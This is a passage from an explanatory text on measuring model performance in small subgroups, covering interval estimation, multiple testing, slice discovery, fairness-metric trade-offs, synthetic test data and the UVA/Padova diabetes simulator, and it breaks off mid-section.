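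The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of seeing a gap where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the comparison is with a much larger group whose sensitivity is already well known, about 100 ill patients are enough. But only one in 1,000 patients in the example is both on dialysis and septic, so a random test set would need about 100,000 patients to include that many. Deliberately collecting extra records of dialysis patients would be far cheaper. The chance of detecting a gap rises quickly with the number of cases. The method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) confirmed a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs with 5 cases and about 95% of runs with 120.

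Dividing a test set by several features at once quickly produces very small groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It has 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age band and race, 8 have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. If one patient in ten returns to hospital within a month, a group of six will often contain no such patient, and the model's sensitivity for that group is then undefined.

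### Checking many groups at once

The more groups a tester checks, the more gaps will appear by chance. If a model does equally well in 20 groups and the tester allows a 5% risk of a false flag in each, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so a gap here counts only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large when no real difference exists, is below 0.0025. This prevents most false flags but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

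The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with a limit of k × α/m, and flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. With 20 groups and α = 10%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012 and the rest are all above 0.2, the tester flags three groups, while Bonferroni at the same 10% would flag only one.

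In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) argue that the standard for flagging a group as badly served should be looser than the standard for certifying it as well served, because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. For certification, they require error margins that hold for all groups at once. Their method resamples the test data many times, records the largest deviation across groups each time after adjusting for group size, and sets the margins wide enough to cover 95% of those deviations.

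One test of the flagging method examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The test used data on 6,781 people to check 58 groups, defined by race, gender and age, for false-alarm rates more than five percentage points above average. It limited the expected share of flags that were wrong to 10%.

### A pass rule with three outcomes

Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group. A group passes if its whole interval is above 80% and fails if its whole interval is below. Otherwise the result is unresolved, as it is for the dialysis patients. Even 10 out of 10 would not pass, because the lower end of its Wilson interval is 72%. The smallest perfect score that passes is 16 out of 16, and correcting for many groups would raise that number.

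Many audits instead pass a group when they find no statistically significant gap. This rewards weak testing because a builder who includes fewer dialysis patients in the test is less likely to find a significant gap for them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating groups with too little data as unresolved and either collecting more data or merging related groups. If someone suspects harm in a group that is too small for either, it suggests examining how the system reaches its decisions and which features it uses.

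### Groups that nobody labelled

Subgroup testing requires records that show who belongs to each group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the records lack this information. Hidden stratification means that one label, such as "collapsed lung", covers several kinds of case that the model handles very differently.

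Their main example is a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

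| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain (80% of them) | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall score mostly reflects the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model performs worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

Reviewing errors by eye reveals a pattern only if the reviewer notices it. Testers can instead list finer categories in advance and label the test set with them. Doing this for a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% revealed a sensitivity of 90.0% on subtle fractures, though there were only 38 of them. This method also misses any category that nobody thought to list.

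The researchers also tried a simple clustering algorithm, which groups images that the model represents similarly. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in a high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have spotted the drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the algorithm failed to separate the groups the researchers already knew about.

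### How often slice discovery finds real groups

Later methods, known as slice discovery, build on this idea. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe one that works in three steps:

1. A network trained on pictures and captions turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images that are alike in content, in their correct label and in the model's answer. Some of these groups, or slices, contain mostly errors.
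3. The method compares each slice with candidate phrases and returns the closest one as a description.

Researchers tested Domino on 1,235 constructed problems, each with a known group that the model handled badly, for example because they had made it rare in training. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, because existing benchmarks rely largely on artificial correlations that don't capture the complexity of real failures (*GH-ESD*, 2025).

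A slice is a set of images, and someone has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed slices to 15 computer-science students and asked them to describe the group that the model performed poorly on. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

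| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice-discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The 73% and 36% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Most of the groups that people described from Domino's slices were real, but Domino missed most of the groups that researchers had planted.

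Students' descriptions were no more reliable for slices that looked convincing. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all slices from the two methods. This is probably because the algorithms look for errors. They may gather the few snowy stop signs that a model misread and leave out the many it read correctly, so a tester who sees the slice will wrongly blame snow. The three students who saw the same slice gave matching descriptions only a quarter of the time. A tester should therefore treat a slice as a guess and check it on new images, as Johnson's team did.

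In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested medical imaging models with a version of Domino that doesn't need the correct diagnoses to form its groups. On chest X-rays, it repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Dividing patients by recorded features such as age and sex had revealed no group with accuracy that low. On skin photographs, it found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions with an accuracy of 5%, so the model must have wrongly flagged nearly all the harmless ones as malignant.

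The skin result is less impressive than it sounds because the method groups images partly by the model's own answers, which the researchers weighted heavily in this experiment. Malignant lesions are rare, so any group of images that the model labels malignant will have low accuracy. The groups did match visible features such as colour and size, though, which a doctor could investigate.

### Borrowing strength from similar groups

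When a known group is too small to judge alone, a tester can use results from other groups to improve the estimate. The simplest way is to pull each group's result towards the average, with a stronger pull on small groups:

estimate = average + w × (group's result − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own result, and τ is how much true results typically vary between groups. For the dialysis patients, σ² is about 160 squared percentage points. If τ is 5 points, w is 25/185, or about 0.14. The estimate is then 90 − 0.14 × 10, or about 89%.

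Estimates like this are usually closer to the truth on average over many groups. But if dialysis patients really are an exception, the formula will hide it. If the model had found only 5 of the 10, the estimate would still have been about 86%.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, borrow information more selectively. They fit a statistical model to the scores that the tested system gives to all patients, with terms for age, sex, race, true outcome and medical details. They simulate scores for the small group and use these to calculate the group's false-alarm rate or AUC. An estimate for Black men aged 39 to 52 can draw on data from younger Black men and from white men of the same age.

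In experiments with known true values, this method usually gave more accurate estimates than plain counting, especially for small groups. It did worse when the statistical model was too simple, for example when the model added up the effects of race and age but the system behaved differently for particular combinations of them. The paper advises checking the fit within each group on held-out data and going back to plain counting where the fit is poor.

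Herlihy and colleagues later found that the intervals from model-based metrics missed the true value too often. Their own method predicts the metric directly and lets a group depart from the general pattern if the data support it strongly enough. On repeated samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, it gave more accurate estimates than either plain counting or model-based metrics. Its intervals were reliable and up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, which is equivalent to having about 50% more cases. At best, then, a group with ten ill patients would be measured about as precisely as one with 15. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes another approach, which is to add synthetic records to small groups.

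### Three medical audits from 2026

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* includes an audit of a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. The model's overall AUC was 0.897 on 9,806 test patients. The audit flagged five groups for having an AUC more than 0.03 below the overall AUC, or predicted and actual death rates that differed by more than two percentage points.

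The drop in AUC was clearest among the 1,840 patients aged 80 or over, who had an AUC of 0.853 (interval 0.829 to 0.875) and the highest death rate, 17.1%. Part of the drop may come from the metric itself, because the overall AUC includes easy comparisons, such as ranking an 85-year-old above a 30-year-old, and the AUC within one age band does not. Comparing sensitivity as well would show whether the model misses a larger share of deaths among old people.

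The evidence on race is weaker. The calibration gap for the 895 Black patients was 2.4 points. If about a tenth of them died, the standard error would be around one point, so even a perfectly calibrated model would exceed the two-point limit about 5% of the time. The audit did not correct for the number of groups and describes its estimates as exploratory.

A finding of "no notable differences" across subgroups can be weak evidence when few people in each subgroup have the disease. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared the usual human readers with a setup that used AI as the second reader, using data on 45,602 women in 29 subgroups. Of these subgroups, 25 each had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Among women scanned on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference.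 Only 35 of those women had cancer, so the gap was equivalent to two more missed cancers. The study found no strong evidence of harm to any subgroup, but it could not rule out a ten-point gap in this one.

Testers of language models can avoid small subgroups by reusing the same cases and changing the patient's stated race and sex. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex, and collected 123,552 answers. Every group therefore had the same number of patients with the same illnesses. The study found ten significant differences in accuracy with basic prompts and none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In four of the ten differences, accuracy was lower for Black patients. An even split among four racial groups would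 give 2.5 each, so this is weak evidence of a particular bias against Black patients.

This design isolates the effect of the words "Black" or "female" in the prompt. It can't show whether a model does worse on real Black patients because their scans or records differ. A model's decision can also depend on race when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) varied the racial make-up of the neighbourhood in real mortgage applications and found differences both in language models' decisions and in the reasons they gave for refusals. An audit of approval rates alone might miss the differences in reasons.

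### Why fair by one metric can be unfair by another

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label from COMPAS. Northpointe, the company that made the program, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true, because when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system generally can't give scores the same meaning for each group and also label non-reoffenders high-risk at the same rate.

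Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, it labels 80% of those who will reoffend as high-risk, and 80% of its high-risk labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
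| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

Among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be labelled likely to reoffend. To equalise these false-alarm rates, the program would have to identify a different share of reoffenders in each group, or a labelled person's chance of reoffending would have to differ between groups. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

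Which metric should take priority depends partly on how the label is used, and people can disagree about this even when they agree on all the numbers. If the label keeps people in jail, there is a strong case for prioritizing the false-alarm rate, because it measures how often people suffer for crimes they would not have committed. If the label only leads to an offer of help finding work, missed cases may matter more.

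People may also disagree about whether the numbers are accurate. COMPAS data record new arrests rather than new crimes, so if police arrest one group more readily, that group's apparent reoffending rate is too high and every metric in the table is wrong. Roy and colleagues describe a similar problem in a widely used health program, which gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because it used the cost of past care to estimate need.

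*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a financial-technology company whose risk model did not use race or gender, and found that the model overestimated risk for some groups and underestimated it for others. Adding race and gender would correct these errors, raising approvals by 1.5 points for women and lowering them by 3 points for Black borrowers, but it would be illegal under US fair-lending law. A regulator therefore has to choose between a lender that ignores race and one that charges equally reliable borrowers the same price.

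The choice of groups involves a similar trade-off. Testing only a few groups can miss failures in smaller ones, as when a model does well for women and for Black patients but badly for Black women. Testing more groups spreads the same data over more comparisons, so more of the results are inconclusive.

### Letting the people affected supply the tests

In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) argue that the debate over metrics distracts from the more important question of whose examples the testers use. They propose letting anyone with a stake in the system, such as an activist group, a journalist or the company's ethics team, collect a set of real cases and set the score that the system must reach on it. A dialysis charity, for instance, could supply 500 patients' records and require a sensitivity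 of 85%. The system counts as fair with respect to a collection of tests only if it passes every one. Some tests stay private so that the builders can't train on them.

This would bring in groups that the builders overlooked, and a charity needn't record race or any other sensitive feature to make its point. The paper also discusses several shortcomings:

- Outsiders often can't run the system at all. A bank is unlikely to let campaigners query its lending model, and people who query a website's system without permission may face legal trouble.
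- Someone could submit fake or deliberately misleading cases to make a good system fail. The proposal allows only real examples, but enforcing that might take sworn statements in court.
- There is no agreed way to combine the results into one score. The researchers leave this out on purpose, because they want the disagreements to stay visible.
- A company could quietly change its model after a complaint. They suggest cryptographic signatures that tie each prediction to one version of the model, though an independent expert would still have to confirm that the company signed with the right version.

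Requiring a system to pass every test also makes small samples a problem again. Suppose 20 groups each submit ten cases and require nine correct answers. A system that is right 90% of the time on every group's cases has a 74% chance of passing any one test, but only about a 0.2% chance of passing all 20. The tests would need many more cases, or pass marks that allow for chance. A dialysis charity can probably gather 500 records, but there may not be 500 patients with a rare disease to draw on.

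## Can synthetic data stand in for missing people?

A hospital that can't find enough patients with a rare condition can try to generate synthetic test data. These are artificial records or images from a generative model, a program that learns the patterns in real examples and produces new ones. (Virtual patients built from the equations of physiology are a separate method.) Testing a model on 10,000 synthetic dialysis patients would give a very narrow confidence interval, even if the generator had learned about dialysis from only 100 real patients.

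### How 3S Testing works

In 2023, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* introduced 3S Testing, short for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing. The method tests a finished model and needs only the model's real test set.

1. Fit a conditional generator to the test set. This kind of generator can produce records with requested features, such as women over 75. The researchers used CTGAN, in which one neural network produces table rows and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The second network's output shows the first how to improve.
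2. Generate many records for the group of interest, including each person's outcome.
3. Run the model on these records and compare its answers with the generated outcomes.
4. Repeat with K generators, each trained from different random starting values.

If Aₖ is the model's score on the records from generator k, the estimate and its variance are

μ = (1/K) Σ Aₖ and σ² = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (Aₖ − μ)²,

and the interval is μ ± 2σ. For example, if five generators give accuracies of 76%, 78%, 80%, 82% and 84%, then μ is 80%, σ is 3.2 points and the interval is about 74% to 86%.

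The interval depends on how much the scores vary across generators. In the 2023 experiments, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower than the usual ones from resampled real data and contained the true score more often. For groups with fewer than ten real records, they widened to between 10 and 20 points, a sign, according to the paper, that the tester should collect more data. But all K generators are trained on the same test set, so they can share an error that the interval won't reflect.

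A tester who ignores the generators' errors will get an even more misleading interval. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, describes work that found severely miscalibrated intervals when analysts treated synthetic records as real. If a model catches 80% of 10,000 synthetic sepsis cases, the textbook interval is 79.2% to 80.8%, no matter how few real cases the generator was trained on.

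### Simulating a different population

3S Testing can also estimate how a model would do in a population with, say, more old people. The tester chooses a new distribution for some features, x_c, and the generator fills in the rest:

p_new(x) = p_new(x_c) × p(x_rest | x_c).

The second factor comes from the original data, so the method assumes that only the chosen features change in frequency and that everything else, including the outcome, keeps its old relation to them. If the chosen feature is age, 80-year-olds at the new hospital must have the same mix of symptoms and diseases as those at the old one. When the test set already has plenty of 80-year-olds, the tester can reweight the real results and doesn't need a generator.

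The assumption fails for the sepsis model that relied on blood-test orders. If a tester simulates the hospital that orders the test for everyone, the generator will carry over the first hospital's 60% sepsis rate among tested patients, when the true rate is 10%. The tester could not detect this error from the first hospital's records.

### The 2023 experiments

The researchers tested the method on groups in five datasets covering incomes, bank customers, drug use, seriously ill hospital patients and Covid-19 patients in Brazil. They compared each estimate with the model's score on a much larger set of real records. For small groups, synthetic records usually gave a closer estimate than the ordinary test set or model-based metrics did.

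For groups defined by two features, the average error was 11.9 points with synthetic records and 20.3 with real ones. The second figure is surprisingly large, because every group in the comparison had at least 100 real test records. Accuracy measured on 100 independent records has a standard error of at most five points, so sampling alone should produce an average error of no more than about four. Something else must have added to the error, so the comparison is weak evidence that synthetic data solve the problem of small samples.

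The error depended heavily on the choice of generator. With CTGAN, it was at most 3 points for four of five racial groups but 17.6 points for the fifth, which made up 9% of the data. The test set would have had about 190 real records from that group, enough to measure accuracy to within about three points on average. Two other generators had errors of 16 to 38 points across the five groups. The researchers recommend choosing the generator whose output is statistically closest to held-out real data. That criterion selected CTGAN but did not reveal its large error for the 9% group.

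Researchers trained models on US data to predict death in prostate cancer patients, then used 3S Testing to estimate the models' accuracy on UK patients. The method used the UK distribution of only a few features and generated the others from US data.

| Method | Information from the UK | Mean error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | Distribution of a few features | 0.023 |
| US test data, resampled to match | Distribution of a few features | 0.180 |
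| Best of three methods that use unlabelled UK data | All features, without outcomes | 0.201 |
| US test data, unchanged | None | 0.258 |

3S Testing also ranked the models correctly. It did badly when it used only one UK feature, presumably because the patients also differed in other ways. This test is more convincing than the paper's experiments with invented shifts, where the researchers built the "true" shifted population by resampling real records, which guaranteed that the method's assumption held.

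Even so, the experiment was easier than real use. In the original US data, 94% of patients survived, but the researchers selected equal numbers of patients who survived and died from both countries. That removed any difference in death rates, which might have been one of the harder things to predict. A similar experiment, from southern to northern Brazil, had a mean error of 0.045, compared with 0.226 for unchanged data. For one model, a neural network, the error was 0.178, while a method using unlabelled northern records had an error of 0.033.

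### How a generator can help without new data

A generator trained on the test set adds no new information, but it can still give a better estimate for a small group because, like model-based metrics, it also uses data from everyone else. Suppose blood pressure and pulse vary together in the same way in all patients, but both run a little higher in dialysis patients. The generator can learn the shared pattern from thousands of people and use the dialysis patients' data only to estimate how much higher their readings are.

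This trades variance for bias:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Testing a model on ten real septic dialysis patients gives an unbiased estimate of its sensitivity, but if the true sensitivity is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 12.6 points. Suppose an estimate from synthetic patients is 5 points too high on average and has a standard deviation of 4 points across test sets. Its typical error is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, about half that of the estimate from real patients.

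With 100 septic dialysis patients, the real test's standard error falls to 4 points. The synthetic estimate's bias alone would now make it worse than the real test, unless the extra patients also reduced that bias. Generating more synthetic patients wouldn't help, since that only measures the generator's version of the group more precisely. So we should expect synthetic data to be useful up to some group size, which depends on the generator's bias, and harmful beyond it.

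### When the generator smooths away the failure

The bias is largest when the small group differs from the majority, which is often why someone wants to test it. Suppose a simple sepsis model flags everyone with a fever. Only 40% of septic patients on dialysis have a fever, compared with 90% of other septic patients. The test set contains 1,000 septic patients, ten of them on dialysis.

| Septic patients | Number | With fever | Model's sensitivity |
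|---|---|---|---|
| Not on dialysis | 990 | 891 | 90% |
| On dialysis, real | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| On dialysis, synthetic | 10,000 | 8,950 | 89.5% |

The generator in the last row learned a single relation between fever and sepsis for all patients, in which (891 + 4)/1,000 = 89.5% of those with sepsis have a fever. It produces dialysis patients with the right ages and kidney results, but when they have sepsis, it gives them fevers as often as everyone else. The model therefore appears to work well for dialysis patients in the synthetic test, when it actually misses six in ten of their sepsis cases.

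Repeating the process with five generators may not help, because they may all smooth the data in the same way. If they give sensitivities of 89%, 90%, 89%, 91% and 90%, the 3S interval is about 88% to 92%. The ten real patients give a Wilson interval of 17% to 69%, which is very wide but correctly rules out 90%. A hospital that replaced the real result with the synthetic one would lose its only evidence of the failure.

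Smoothing can also make a good model look bad. If the model used low blood pressure instead of fever to detect sepsis in dialysis patients, a generator that did not reproduce this pattern would create septic dialysis patients whom the model failed to flag. The hospital might then reject a working model because of errors in the synthetic data.

A generator with enough capacity and enough dialysis patients could learn the exception, but ten cases provide little basis for telling whether the missing fevers are a real pattern or chance. One alternative is to use real patients with unconfirmed diagnoses, since hospitals often have many more of them. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) develops a method for doing this. It also warns that an earlier method, which relied on stronger assumptions, could give results that were biased but very precise, as in the fever example,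 when those assumptions failed.

### Later tests on tables and hospital records

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derived a limit on how far a synthetic test can overstate a model's error. They divide the possible cases into small regions. If region i contains a share pᵢ of real cases, and the model's loss on synthetic cases there differs from its loss on real ones by dᵢ on average, then

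true error ≥ synthetic error − Σ pᵢdᵢ.

A better generator makes dᵢ smaller and the limit tighter. But measuring dᵢ accurately takes many real cases with known answers, and a tester who had those could measure the true error directly.

In the paper's experiments, the size of the problem varied by dataset. For eight models that predicted which bank customers would open a savings account, plain synthetic tests gave error rates of 18% to 24%, about twice the true rates of 9% to 12%. The generator had trained on the large set of real records that supplied the true rates, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap. On income data, the synthetic error rates were within three percentage points of the truth. The paper's method selects synthetic cases to estimate a lower limit on the error, and on the bank data this limit was never more than three points below the true rate. A tester could use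 such a limit to reject a bad model, but not to show that a model is safe.

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic data on intensive-care records, with patients divided into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers randomly split each group's records, using 80% to establish the model's true AUC and the other 20% as a typical small test set. Synthetic patients from two existing generators gave a closer estimate of that AUC than the small test set in 44% to 72% of groups, depending on the dataset and prediction task. A generator that the researchers trained to match the real distribution more closely did so in 72% to 84% of groups.

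These results make the synthetic patients look better than they would in practice, because the generators had trained on all of the records, including the 80% used as the ground truth. A hospital with only the small test set would have to train its generator on far less. Some errors also remained large. For predicting death in one of the two databases, the improved generator reduced the average error in AUC from 0.142 to 0.081, still well above the 0.03 drop treated as a warning sign in the intensive-care audit described earlier.

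The study also found that synthetic data good enough for training may not be good enough for testing. With one generator, a model trained on synthetic patients lost only 0.003 of AUC on real ones, but when a model trained on real patients was tested on synthetic ones, its AUC was off by 0.019. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to slight smoothing in the synthetic data, which a model can adapt to during training but not afterward.

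In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) provide more direct evidence of distortion within groups. They trained four kinds of generator on a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults in which the true relations between features and heart disease were known. All four reproduced the overall distributions, though two produced too little variation between people in values such as blood pressure.

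The researchers then fitted risk models to the synthetic records, checked their predictions against the original cohort, and measured how far the calibration slope was from its ideal value of 1. For the best generator, the deviation was 0.048 overall, slightly better than the 0.065 from the original records. When they divided people into five groups by neighbourhood disadvantage, the deviation rose to between 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original records. Errors in opposite directions had probably cancelled in the overall figure. Each group contained at least 16% of the cohort, so a generator can distort relations even in groups that are not small. The experiment used synthetic data for training rather than testing, but a distorted relation between risk factors and disease would affect both.

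### Synthetic chest scans

Medical images are harder to generate than tables, but image generators have improved quickly. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator, on 62,829 cross-sectional CT images, or slices, of the chest. A text prompt specified the patient's age and sex and whether the scan should show Covid-19. The researchers then ran a Covid-19 classifier, trained on other real patients, on 16,761 real slices and an equal number of synthetic ones.

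| Measure | Real slices | Synthetic slices |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9996 | 0.9985 |
| Sensitivity | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Share of Covid-19 flags that were correct | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.984 | 0.949 |

The Matthews correlation combines true and false positives and negatives into one score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The scores look similar, but the classifier made errors on 0.4% of real slices and 1.3% of synthetic ones. A failure probability estimated from the synthetic test would therefore be more than three times the rate on real slices.

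Part of the gap came from the threshold, the score above which the classifier reports Covid-19. In a comparison on a larger set of slices, the Matthews correlation was 0.047 lower on synthetic images than on real ones at the default threshold of 0.5. The gap fell to 0.026 with a threshold of 0.24, chosen on real validation images, and to 0.017 with a threshold of 0.09, chosen on the synthetic images themselves. The paper advises against choosing the threshold on synthetic images, because doing so hides some of the error they introduce. A hospital should set the threshold on real data and use it for tests on both real and synthetic images.

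To compare results by age and sex, the researchers pooled two sets of real scans and split them into a reference set of 746 patients and a test set of 187. They generated as many synthetic slices as the reference set contained. The table gives the average error in the Matthews correlation for each group, measured against the reference set.

| Group's size in the small real test | Error of the small real test | Error of the synthetic test |
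|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 slices | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

This is the crossover that the bias-variance argument predicts. The synthetic test also ranked the seven comparable groups in the same order as the reference set (a rank correlation of 1.00), while the small real test had a rank correlation of 0.61. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend using synthetic images to find which groups need attention, then estimating the size of the problem from the synthetic test for small groups and from the real test for large ones.

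The limit of 1,500 slices corresponds to only about 17 patients, since the small test had about 90 slices per patient. Slices from one patient resemble each other, so the number of patients probably matters more than the number of slices. The researchers also say that the limit depends on the generator and that testers should recalibrate it for each one.

Another hospital may not see the same benefit. The generator's training images made up 72% of the pool that supplied both real test sets, so it had already learned from many of the reference patients. It also controlled age poorly. A separate classifier identified the requested age group in only 37% of the synthetic images, compared with 20% expected by chance, although some of those errors may be the classifier's own. Unexpectedly, the synthetic test was more accurate for small groups than for large ones, even though the generator had more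 examples of the large ones. With so few groups, the test's accuracy on the small ones may be partly luck.

### Combinations with no real examples

A generator's training data may include old patients, Asian patients and women, but no old Asian women with a particular disease. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, addressed this by encoding age, sex and race separately and then combining them. They removed 16 combinations from the chest X-ray training data, eight at a time, and generated images of the missing groups. For all 16, their images were on average closer to the real ones than those from two competing generators. Two radiologists who didn't know which generator had made each image also gave the new method the highest average scores of the three for realistic anatomy.

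That is good evidence that the method can combine the visible effects of age, sex and race, but weaker evidence that it works for diseases that look different only in one combination, because the generator has no example of the exception to learn from. The fever problem is worst in these cases, since there aren't even ten real patients to check the synthetic result against. But the paper reports that its synthetic images made estimates of a classifier's performance on rare combinations more accurate, so the assumption seems to have worked reasonably well for the findings it tested.

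### Evidence from object detection

Synthetic images have a longer history in object detection, where a model finds and labels things such as vehicles in a picture. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues reviewed this work in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) and found that researchers have studied synthetic images much less for testing than for training.

For testing, the main advantage of synthetic data is control. Real photographs of foggy and clear streets also differ in traffic, season and time of day, so a lower score in fog could have several causes. A tester with a simulator can add fog to one scene and keep everything else the same. The review cites a study in which simulated environments reproduced many of the performance trends from real tests. As with driving simulators, though, a simulated test can reproduce a trend and still give inaccurate rates.

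Synthetic images also tend to have less variation in fine texture than photographs. That could make a vehicle stand out more clearly from the grass behind it and make the test too easy.

Several studies in the review found that varied images often help training more than realistic ones do. The same may not be true of test images. Training a detector on vehicles under purple skies may teach it to ignore the colour of the sky, but its score under purple skies is weak evidence of its failure rate on an ordinary road.

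A few real images can be used to check a score from synthetic data. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in thousands of synthetic foggy scenes, but only 40 of 50 in real fog. The Wilson interval for the real result is 67% to 89%, so the synthetic score is almost certainly too high. If the synthetic score had been 85%, the real result would have been consistent with it, but also with a detector that misses three in ten vehicles.

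## What can virtual patients and simulated hospitals test?

Generators fitted to records are a poor guide to conditions that the records don't cover. Testers can instead simulate a population using equations or rules that describe how a body or a hospital works. They can then change the size of a meal or the number of doctors and calculate the result, even if no hospital has recorded that situation.

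### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program called the controller chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too little insulin lets glucose rise above the usual limit of 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which damages blood vessels over years. Too much insulin pushes glucose below 70 mg/dL, which can deprive the brain of fuel within minutes.

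Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for testing controllers. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, set out its equations. The model tracks two amounts of glucose, Gₚ in the blood and fast-reacting tissues and Gₜ in slower tissues such as muscle:

change in Gₚ per minute = P + M − B − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ

change in Gₜ per minute = k₁Gₚ − k₂Gₜ − U.

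P is the glucose that the body itself produces, mainly in the liver, and M is the glucose that arrives from a meal. B is the constant use by the brain and red blood cells, and E is what the kidneys excrete when glucose is high. The terms with k₁ and k₂ move glucose between the two compartments. U is the use that depends on insulin:

U = (V₀ + V₁X) × Gₜ / (K + Gₜ).

X is the effect of insulin, which lags behind the insulin level in the blood. More insulin raises U and lowers P. Other equations describe digestion and the slow passage of injected insulin from the skin to the blood.

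A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's 26 free parameters. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. The developers had reliable parameter data only for adults without diabetes, so they kept the variation between those adults and shifted the averages, for example by assuming that children respond more strongly to insulin. The virtual children were therefore based on adult data, although the developers compared the resulting glucose curves with those of real children.

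In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in place of animal trials for testing insulin controllers. In April it approved a human trial of a controller based on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients cover the differences between people better than a few animals can, but warn that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people. Dalla Man and colleagues note that the FDA's acceptance covered only single meals, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic because the model's parameters stayed the same all day.

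### A simulated day

With a controller in the loop, a simulated day repeats the same cycle from morning to night:

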